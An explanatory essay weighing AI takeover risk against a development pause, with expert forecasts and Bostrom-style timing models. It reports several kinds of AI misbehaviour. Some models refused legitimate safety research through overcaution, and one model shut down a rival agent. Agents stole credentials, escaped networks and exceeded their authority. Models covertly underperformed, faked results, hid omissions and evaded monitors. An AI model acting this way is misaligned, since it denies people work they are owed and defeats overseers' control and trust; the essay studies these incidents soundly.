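Models also break rules in less dramatic ways. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It is well established that models sometimes break rules to finish a task, but much less clear how often they do so in everyday use, because the rate can't be calculated from a count of known cases alone.

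### Do models have lasting aims of their own?

An agent that cheats on a test is pursuing a goal its developer set, and that goal normally ends with the test. To show that real models have lasting goals, as Skynet does in the Terminator films, researchers would need to find a model that pursues the same unintended goal across different tasks, especially when this makes it do worse at the task it was given.

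The Hugging Face incident comes closest to Skynet in one respect. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group, as instrumental convergence predicts. But other agents, unlike Skynet, agreed to experiments that could crash their own runs or ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One wrote that its own prospects were already near zero, so sacrificing itself was rational. This behaviour is poor evidence of a drive to survive, but it is still worrying because a takeover by many copies of a model would require this kind of cooperation.

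In October 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would shape future models. The model appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, so the finding doesn't show that it has hostile goals. But Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, which would make misalignment harder to train away.

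An Anthropic experiment also provides some evidence about how bad aims might arise. Researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. According to MPost's *Anthropic Study Reveals Claude AI Developing Deceptive Behaviors Without Explicit Training* (2025), other misconduct increased as soon as the model learned to cheat. In 12% of trials, it sabotaged code in ways that could hide cheating from researchers. When asked simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in half of its answers. The experiment suggests that learning to cheat can lead a model to broader misconduct, but these rates don't describe ordinary models because the researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable.

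*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models, although OpenAI later caught a newer model quietly doing worse work on some safety tasks. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in August 2026, but only from "very low" to "low", the Japanese trade publication ITmedia reported. In one of the experiments behind that decision, Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent that shared its workspace.

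These findings show some of what a lasting aim would involve, but no model that clearly has one. The lack of a clear case is only mildly reassuring, because a model with such an aim would have reason to hide it during tests, and Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of the misconduct it later found.

### Would such aims lead to a takeover?

Incidents can show whether the conditions for a takeover exist, though none can show directly that one would succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists capability, propensity and opportunity as necessary for a system to escape control, and all three were present on a small scale at Hugging Face. The agents found new security flaws and used them against an outside company, on systems that nobody was watching closely enough.

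The AIs were still far from being able to hold on to power. They got in one another's way, misunderstood how the test worked and lost access once Hugging Face revoked their credentials. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The attack might have been prevented if that monitoring had been running during these tests.

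But monitoring also has weaknesses. Anthropic found that its new monitors for sabotage and extreme recklessness would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A system that could deliberately mislead its monitors would be harder to catch.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, agreed and added that it might be the last. The incident makes takeover more plausible than it was a year earlier, because it showed that models can attack without orders. It doesn't show whether a more capable model would try to take lasting control, or whether people could stop it.

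### The sceptics' best case

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, has long rejected the takeover scenario. He argues that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In his view, humans compete for status because they evolved as social animals, and a machine would have no such drive unless someone built it in. He also thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a good model of the physical world and cannot plan properly. In late 2025 he left Meta to found a company that builds a different kind of AI system. He expects engineers to give such systems fixed objectives and guardrails that the systems cannot ignore.

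LeCun is right that intelligence does not imply ambition. But the agents at Hugging Face sought administrator access because it seemed useful, even though they had no evolved desire for status. They also didn't need to understand the physical world to break into servers. LeCun's proposed guardrails would solve the problem if they worked, but someone would first have to demonstrate them in a system as capable as the ones he wants to replace.

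Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a case that fits the recent evidence better. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They argue that organisations adopt powerful technologies slowly, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences. A company would not put an AI system in charge of something vital until it had proved reliable in less important work. Meanwhile, people would learn to control it with ordinary tools such as audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and would rather make society resilient than restrict development.

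Much of what happened in 2026 supports them. The immediate failures were a misconfigured connection, unpatched software and tests without live monitoring. Engineers know how to fix all of these. In AISI's case, human caution stopped the attack. Better security might solve these problems, so a halt would be a drastic response.

Their argument has two weak points. They assume people decide how much power a system gets, but the agents at Hugging Face took access nobody had granted them, before any customer had used the main model involved. They also treat good behaviour in minor roles as evidence of good behaviour in important ones. That works for a faulty machine, which fails at unpredictable moments, but not for a system that behaves well because it expects to gain from doing so.

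The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both groups agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI far more general than today's would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Much of the remaining dispute is about how quickly such systems will come and whether ordinary institutions can adapt in time.

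### What do experts' probabilities mean?

Many researchers have tried to put a number on the danger. The best-known estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand:

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
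| Superforecasters in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | AI causes human extinction within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun, 2024 | AI causes human extinction | Below 0.01% |

The first row comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), a survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted replied. The median rose to 10% when the question was narrowed to extinction or disempowerment caused by an inability to control AI. The two medians are inconsistent, because one way for a disaster to happen cannot be more likely than the disaster as a whole. Different respondents answered the two questions, but the gap still suggests that many were giving an impression of danger rather than calculating a probability.

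The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on a simple survey by holding a tournament in 2022. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, exchanged arguments for months and competed for prizes for accuracy and persuasion, yet the two groups' views barely converged. The institute then had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the risk for weeks. Afterwards, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from deeper assumptions, such as how quickly the world can change and who bears the burden of proof.

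A good forecasting record does not settle the matter either. The superforecasters in the tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups underestimated progress. But the institute found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on such short-term questions and their estimates of the risk of extinction.

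Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but there are no earlier AI takeovers to count. There is also no accepted theory for calculating the risk, and if the event happened, no forecasters would be left to check their predictions. They are right that a figure such as 5% is not a measurement. But the figures do show that many people who know the technology do not consider the risk negligible. Governments also have to decide what to do without a reliable probability, and doing nothing because the risk is unproven amounts to treating it as very small.

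Fortunately, one part of the decision does not depend on the exact number. In the break-even example given earlier, a restriction that held cut the risk to 40% of its original level, and a failed attempt raised it to 120%. If those proportions stay the same, the original risk *p* cancels out:

(1.2*p* − *p*) / (1.2*p* − 0.4*p*) = 25%

The restriction needs the same 25% chance of holding whether *p* is large or small, but its benefit grows with *p*. With a 50% chance of holding, it lowers the risk by a fifth. That is 0.6 percentage points for the experts' 3%, equivalent to 48 million lives in a world of eight billion people. It is equivalent to about 6 million lives for the superforecasters' 0.38%, and 160,000 for LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%. People who disagree about the danger can therefore agree that a restriction would reduce it, but disagree about how much to give up for that reduction.

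## Would a pause make later AI safer or more dangerous?

In the break-even example, a restriction that holds cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than half. Some AI researchers reject this assumption. They think even a pause that everybody obeyed could make later AI more dangerous, because safety research would stall while computing power kept growing.

### The case for more time

Supporters of a pause argue that alignment research is behind, and by 2026 some people building frontier models agreed. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Companies reward a model for behaving well in training, but the model later meets situations that training didn't cover, and no satisfactory theory predicts what it will do in them. OpenAI therefore relies on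 checking its models, mainly by reading the reasoning they write before they act. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September, he warned that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

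Most engineers can manage without a complete theory because they learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse. Yudkowsky argues that people could not do this after a takeover because they would have lost the control they needed to correct the mistake. The first system capable of a takeover therefore has to be safe from the start. Soares compares the task to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. The comparison applies only to a takeover. People did get a second try after a lesser failure, the attack on Hugging Face. A pause would give them more time to study such failures, which might help them learn to avoid a takeover.

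Time matters because capabilities are rising fast. METR measures them by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached up to 27 hours. If the trend held for another year, the horizon would grow by a factor of

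2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

A one-year pause would prevent this rise, which would move models from tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours to tasks that take almost seven working weeks.

The trend may not continue. According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate it only slightly more than triples in a year. The research group Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train a model on answers that a computer checks. It cautioned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

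Progress also looks slower in everyday research. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a horizon of roughly three hours, compared with 27 in METR's tests. The writer Ramez Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. Still, the agents' success rate on these tasks had doubled in seven months, from 23% in March, so even by this measure AI can change a lot in a year.

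### When does a pause gain time?

A pause holds capabilities back, but safety research may slow down too, and capabilities may catch up afterwards. A simple model shows how these effects combine. Let *d* be the length of the pause in years, and *f* the speed of safety research during the pause as a share of its normal speed. Let *h* be the time lost to faster progress afterwards. For example, if a dangerous system was three years of work away when the pause began, but arrives only two years after the pause ends, *h* is one year. The pause leaves researchers with more safety work done by the time the dangerous system arrives if

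*f* × *d* > *h*

A two-year pause with safety research at half speed adds one year's worth of safety work. If catch-up growth in capabilities then takes away six months, the pause has still gained six months, but if it takes away eighteen, the pause has done harm. In the worst case, capabilities return to exactly where they would have been without a pause. Catch-up growth has then taken away the full two years, and the pause helps only if safety research runs faster than normal while it lasts.

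The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a detailed case against a pause in 2023. In terms of this model, she argued that *f* would be low and *h* high. (She also feared that work would move to less careful countries, and that a government strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause could become a tyranny.)

### Does safety research need the newest models?

Belrose first argues that a pause would limit the feedback alignment researchers get. Nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so engineers watch how it behaves, correct it, and repeat. A pause would confine researchers to old models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4 or weaker. She thought developers could already align GPT-4 quite well, so there was little more to learn from it.

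Belrose also pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They wrote theory, debated philosophy and ran small experiments with simple agents. She described this period as the field's last "pause" and judged that it had produced very little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then the leading centre for such theory, has said that its efforts failed.

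Her history is fair about solutions. The methods that companies use came from work on large models, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Pachocki, who wants the industry to slow down, agrees that concrete progress on alignment has been "very intertwined" with general AI progress. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning became possible only once models reasoned in writing. But the early theorists were better at foreseeing problems, including the instrumental convergence that appeared in the Hugging Face attack. The field was also tiny before 2020, so its slow progress is weak evidence about what thousands of researchers would achieve in a pause today, with far more capable models to study.

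An incident at OpenAI supports Belrose's claim that researchers can learn things from new models that they cannot learn from old ones. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff were trying out a model trained for long tasks when it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. Work on GPT-4 would not have revealed these failures. But OpenAI then paused access to the model, which gave staff time to apply what they had learned. They built new tests, improved the model's alignment and began monitoring whole sessions instead of single actions before restoring limited access.

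OpenAI paused again after the Hugging Face attack, this time for longer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Engineers further isolated the training systems from the internet and extended monitoring to all training and testing in which the stronger models used tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements.

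The work done in this pause was tested on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be offline found a way through the network's defences and reached a public chatbot. In July, OpenAI had noticed its agents' attack only days after Hugging Face had shut them out. This time a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That was slower than the rules OpenAI had announced in August, which gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to stop. The pause had made failures much easier to catch, but it had not stopped the agent from trying to get online.

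Security can improve in a few weeks, but alignment seems to take longer. Belrose hoped that each generation of AI would be only slightly stronger than the last, so that people could use well-tested older models to help align the new one. But companies now release new models faster than researchers can explain their faults. In August 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was quietly doing worse work on some safety research. They still had not established the cause in November, when the company released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers had the newest model, as Belrose's argument requires, but too little time to understand it.

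The same case bears on another of her claims. She argued that training is unusually powerful because engineers can read and change every number in a model. She thought the training program was very hard to trick, since it adjusts whatever part of the model produces a bad result, including any secret plan. But training can only favour what scores well. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a detailed Chinese account of OpenAI's investigation, reports that Astra's fault was almost absent at the start of reinforcement learning and grew as training went on. In certain tests, one of the automated graders had given quietly withholding help a higher score than either refusing openly or doing the whole job. OpenAI could not confirm that this grader caused the problem. Access to the model's numbers did help. When researchers subtracted the changes that one set of training examples had made to them,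 the fault disappeared, although this is not a normal way to train a model and did not settle the cause.

All this suggests that *f* would be much higher now than Belrose expected in 2023. A pause would leave researchers with models that cheat, cooperate in attacks and sometimes recognise tests, and with many unexplained failures. It could even push *f* above one if companies moved people and computing power from capabilities to safety. OpenAI has already shifted some effort this way. The time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the Hugging Face attack. *f* would probably fall over a pause of many years, because researchers would gradually run out of things to learn from these models.

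### Can AI do the safety research?

Some developers hope to overcome the shortage of time by having AI do alignment research. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as a human one, then use it to solve alignment for superintelligence, all within four years. If such a researcher were close, pausing just before it arrived would lose more than it gained, because a year of human work would replace a year in which thousands of automated researchers might do far more.

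OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, is the most direct evidence on whether people can trust AI with safety research. Astra's users at the company had complained that it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. To test this, researchers prepared pairs of programming tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the capabilities version and about 10% in the safety version, nearly 40% fewer. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

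Open refusals explain little of the gap. ITHome reports that it was still 5 percentage points after researchers excluded these cases. It shrank to 0.75 points only when researchers removed every case in which Astra's reasoning included some ethical doubt. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding its abilities or deliberately obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the most likely explanation.

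Safety research can look like wrongdoing, for example when researchers train a model to evade monitors in order to improve the monitors. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, suggesting that such work resembles requests a model has learned to refuse, but not closely enough for it to refuse outright. The post also quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who replied to a similar defence that an aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help. Hobbhahn's explanation makes a deliberate plot less likely, but, as Nanda's reply implies, the person relying on the work needs to know when the model is holding back.

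Researchers could tolerate slower work if they knew about it. One researcher at OpenAI was stuck for days on a project about sabotage by AI, then made quick progress after switching to another model. Hidden omissions are more dangerous, because a researcher who misses one could draw the wrong conclusion about whether a model is safe. In one case, Astra removed some of the test cases from a safety evaluation without clearly explaining why. In another, it left a grading model's reasoning out of a data file and decided not to mention this in its summary.

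AI also has trouble with the parts of safety research that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A company can measure in minutes whether a training program is faster, but it may take an expert to recognise a good safety test. Automation may therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's investigation at Anthropic found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The investigation also found that most of the acceleration probably came from AI's contribution to research.

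So the hope for automated alignment research is a weaker objection to a pause than it first appears. During a pause on training stronger models, companies could still use existing models for safety work. The objection succeeds only if the next generation would be much better at this work and just as trustworthy. With Astra, the newer model had a fault that the older one didn't have.

### Would computing power pile up?

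Belrose's second argument concerns hardware overhang, the computing power that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. If governments forbid larger training runs but allow chips to keep improving, a company can train a model on far more computing power than anyone has used before when the ban ends. Capabilities that would have arrived in several steps, with time to study each, could arrive in one. Belrose considers such jumps the main source of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, because people would have little time to notice and correct a mistake.

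She assumed that the amount of calculation a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had from 2006 to 2021. A ten-year pause contains four doublings and a twenty-year pause contains eight:

2⁴ = 16 and 2⁸ = 256

The same money would then buy 16 or 256 times as much training. Existing models would also improve during the pause, because cheaper computing would let them try more ideas and check their work for longer. The final jump would therefore be somewhat smaller, but the pause would never have fully stopped progress.

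These figures cover only the price of computing, not how much of it companies buy. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, quarterly sales would grow more than sixfold during a two-year pause, whereas Belrose's rate gives a factor of only 1.7 over the same period. If chip factories carried on as before, even a short pause could therefore leave a considerable overhang.

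But chip development and production might slow during a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) points out that AI is one of the main markets for these chips, so a pause would weaken the reason to develop and build them. Companies would still want chips to run existing models for their customers, so sales would probably slow rather than collapse. Governments could also restrict the chips themselves. Belrose expected this to be politically harder than restricting training, since the same processors have many ordinary uses. Most of the proposals she was answering did not include restrictions on chips.

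Better training methods can accumulate during a pause, as chips can. If a ban covers only large training runs, researchers can keep finding ways to get more from each unit of computing power, and developers can apply all these improvements to large runs at once when the ban ends. However, some of this progress depends on large runs. Pachocki describes AI research as largely experimental and says that meaningful improvements in method tend to come with access to more computing power. Researchers limited to small experiments would probably discover less, so a pause would slow this source of overhang without stopping it.

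A government could also end a pause in stages. Suppose that a two-year pause leaves the available computing power 2.7 doublings above the legal limit on training, as Epoch AI's growth rate implies. Regulators then let the limit double every six months, while computing power goes on doubling every nine months. Each year the limit rises by 2 doublings and the available computing power by 1.33, so the limit catches up after

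2.67 / (2 − 1.33) ≈ 4 years

Training runs would grow fourfold a year over that period instead of 2.5-fold. Progress would still be faster than normal, as Belrose says it would be during any phased end to a pause, but companies could test the models at each step. She also worries that by the time a pause ended, pausing might have become a partisan issue, and a new government might abolish the limit all at once.

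AI Impacts looked for overhang in several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies, searching for a steady rise, a pause imposed from outside, and then a burst of growth back to the old trend. It found no clear example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress almost stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, but engineers kept improving aircraft engines. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years without quite reaching the old trend. Fibre-optic cables fitted the pattern better, but their pause had a technical cause, since the next generation needed three improvements at once.

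AI Impacts suggests that such bursts are rare partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely, and because investors and students turn to other fields while it lasts. These are reasons to expect AI to resume slowly too, but the search is weaker evidence than it seems from the number of graphs, because very few of those technologies ever faced a ban. A commenter on AI Impacts' page objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. Pachocki says that growing computing power is the main driver of AI progress, which supports the commenter's premise.

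Partial catch-up growth after a pause therefore seems more likely than complete catch-up. For a pause of a year or two, the gain in safety research would probably outweigh the danger from this growth, especially if the pause ended in stages. But a halt of ten or twenty years could end in the sort of jump Belrose describes, unless it restricted chips and research as well as training.

### Is it better to pause now or later?

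Belrose's feedback argument is more convincing against pausing too early than against pausing at all. If researchers learn most from the most advanced models, a month of pause is more useful when those models are closer to dangerous ones. The best time to pause would then be just before a system could take control, when researchers could study models very similar to the dangerous ones. A later pause might also win more support, because the evidence of danger would be harder to dismiss. If governments paused early and nothing alarming happened, the public might decide the warnings were false and oppose another pause.

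Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that other people will build dangerous AI, and defenders will need powerful, aligned systems to find security flaws and stop hostile agents. He believes there is only a short time to secure critical computer systems with the best models available, but adds that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness. His argument also supports using current models for defence, which a pause on training would allow.

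Waiting to pause requires someone to recognise the right moment. Developers judge how dangerous a model is mainly by testing it, and tests become less informative as models learn to recognise them. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's own evaluations found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If this continues, researchers will have less reason to trust their test results as the systems they study become more dangerous.

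Rapid AI progress makes a pause even harder to time. If a government needed six months to agree on a pause after a clear warning, and METR's trend held, the time horizon would roughly triple before the pause began. A late pause would also leave the dangerous model in existence. Someone could steal its weights during the pause and make it more capable through further training. The model could also cause harm before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

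Bostrom's formal model of when to pause also counts what people lose by waiting. Considering safety alone, it makes sense to pause whenever developers know of serious failures in their current models that they cannot yet explain or reliably catch. That was the case in late 2026, so a pause then would have given researchers useful work to do immediately. After they had dealt with those failures and were learning little more, regulators could allow a modest increase in capability, then pause development again if new failures appeared. Repeated short pauses would keep giving researchers new models, as Belrose wants, and would leave less time for chips to accumulate between increases.

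OpenAI came close to this pattern in 2026. It stopped some training in July and again in September. It also abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done. But the company decided for itself when to stop and when it had learned enough to continue, while its competitors went on training. Pachocki wants to replace such private decisions with widely mandated safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce.

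## What would delay cost, and when is it worth it?

Even a pause that makes later AI safer deprives people of whatever more advanced AI would have given them in the meantime. The largest possible loss is of life. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from disease and old age. Anyone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing has to count a year's delay as tens of millions of deaths.

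In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows from that expectation. The paper surprised many of his readers because he had spent two decades warning about human extinction. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The patient may reasonably accept considerable risk, and may wait for a better surgeon, but cannot wait indefinitely.

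### Launch now or never?

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (just over 30). With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

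(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as *x* is below about 97%.

This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The calculation also assumes that everyone benefits. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the treatments might reach only the very rich. If one person in ten received them, the average would still be 176 years and the limit would be 77%, but the other nine would risk death for no extra years of life.

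The 97% limit also depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many economic models discount the future, often by about 3% a year. At that rate, Bostrom's 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, the 40 years are worth 18, and the limit falls to 44%.

Economists who measure the benefit in wealth can arrive at a far lower figure. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) asked what risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for humanity should accept to raise economic growth from 1.75% a year to 30%. With 3% discounting, the answer is about 45% if doubling people's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare however rich they are, but only about 0.28% under the higher risk aversion that they consider realistic. In the second case, welfare approaches a ceiling as people get richer, so even enormous wealth cannot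 make up for much risk of extinction.

Much of the gap between 0.28% and 97% comes from different assumptions about what superintelligence would provide. Bostrom cites a 2024 study by the economist Charles Jones, who found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. The case for hurrying therefore depends mainly on a medical prediction that nobody can yet test.

### How long is it worth waiting?

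People need not choose between now and never, because they can wait while safety research reduces the risk. A simplified example, which is not Bostrom's own calculation, shows how the trade-off works. Let *P*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and let safety research reduce it at a rate *k*, so that after *t* years it is *P*₀·e^(−*kt*). Meanwhile, people face a yearly hazard *m*, the chance of dying before the launch. If we ignore the value of life before the launch, the aim is to maximise a person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch:

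e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*₀·e^(−*kt*))

Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer but gives people more time to die of something else. The two effects balance when the risk of launching has fallen to

*m* / (*m* + *k*)

Suppose that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. A hazard of 2.5% a year corresponds to Bostrom's 40 remaining years of life. The best time to launch is then when the risk reaches 2.5/12.5, or 20%, which takes

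ln(50/20) / 0.10 ≈ 9 years

Bostrom's fuller model gives 9.4 years for nearly the same case. The table shows his best delays for an initial risk of 50%. Each column includes the changes from the columns to its left.

| Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | With 3% discounting | Life after launch twice as good | With risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once | Launch at once |
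| 1% | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Risk aversion here means that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Bostrom observes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left.

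In all four versions, the best choice is to wait a few years if safety research works quickly. If it hardly works, the best choice is to launch at once or never, depending on how much the distant future counts. The second case matters because the strongest supporters of a halt, such as Yudkowsky, are also the most pessimistic about alignment. Under the basic model, someone who sees a 95% risk and no prospect of reducing it should launch immediately, since 95% is below the 97% limit. With 3% discounting, the same person should never launch.

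Even the best time to launch can be dangerous. In the version of the model with risk aversion, the best time is after 8.4 years, when a launch still has a 21% risk of killing everyone. If safety research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is 48%.

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year also overstates the harm of short delays. Among eight billion people, it would mean 200 million deaths next year, more than three times the real number. The actual rate is about 0.8%, and it will rise only gradually as the people now alive age. With a rate of 1%, the wait in the simplified example is 17 years instead of 9.

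Other medical progress would further reduce the harm from waiting. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause is 1.3 years at ordinary death rates, but 6.3 years if doctors can already keep people as safe from death as healthy 20-year-olds. With a lower discount rate, it is almost 15 years. A ban on superintelligence alone would let researchers keep using less capable AI to look for such treatments, so people would lose only the extra benefit that superintelligence would have brought.

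### Hurry first, pause later

The models so far assume that safety research makes steady progress and that superintelligence is ready to launch. Bostrom next divides the time before wide release into two phases. In the first, nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not distinguish sharply from superintelligence. In the second, AGI exists but its developer has not released it widely. Like Belrose, he expects researchers to learn most from the most advanced system, so he assumes that safety research speeds up when AGI arrives but soon slows down.

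In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, and then 5% a year again. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to pause for the first 1.3 years after AGI arrives, when safety progress is fastest, which lowers the risk at launch to about 20%.

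If people could also speed up the first phase, the best strategy in the model would be to skip the five years entirely and still pause for 1.3 years before launching. They would launch 3.7 years earlier than AGI would otherwise have arrived, at a risk of about 26%. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is an argument against pausing now but for pausing later.

The percentages are assumptions, and Bostrom advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers. A more serious weakness is that the scenario assumes AGI is harmless until its developer releases it. The attack on Hugging Face gives reason to doubt this. Bostrom does consider a second phase that is more dangerous, for example because near-AGI systems help people make biological weapons, but this only shortens the pauses he recommends.

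Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, counts the danger from every model along the way as well as from the last one in the paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan agrees that safety research may become more productive later. But a late pause cannot undo a disaster an earlier model has caused. Hurrying through the first phase therefore makes sense only if the systems built in it are safe enough.

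### Whose survival counts?

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which considers only what happens to people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might be born later. On that view, extinction is far worse than eight billion deaths, because it also prevents all future lives. Humanity's survival therefore matters most, and the ordinary deaths of individuals do not threaten it.

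The simplified example shows how much this choice matters. The initial risk is still 50%, and safety research still progresses at 10% a year. If the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity is 0.1%, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. That takes 39 years instead of 9.

| Launch date | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today survives the wait and the launch | Chance that humanity survives both |
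|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 9 years | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% |

Under both views, launching now is a mistake. But the plan that is best for humanity leaves people alive today worse off than an immediate launch would. The disagreement is about what people owe to those not yet born, so better forecasts of AI risk could not settle it.

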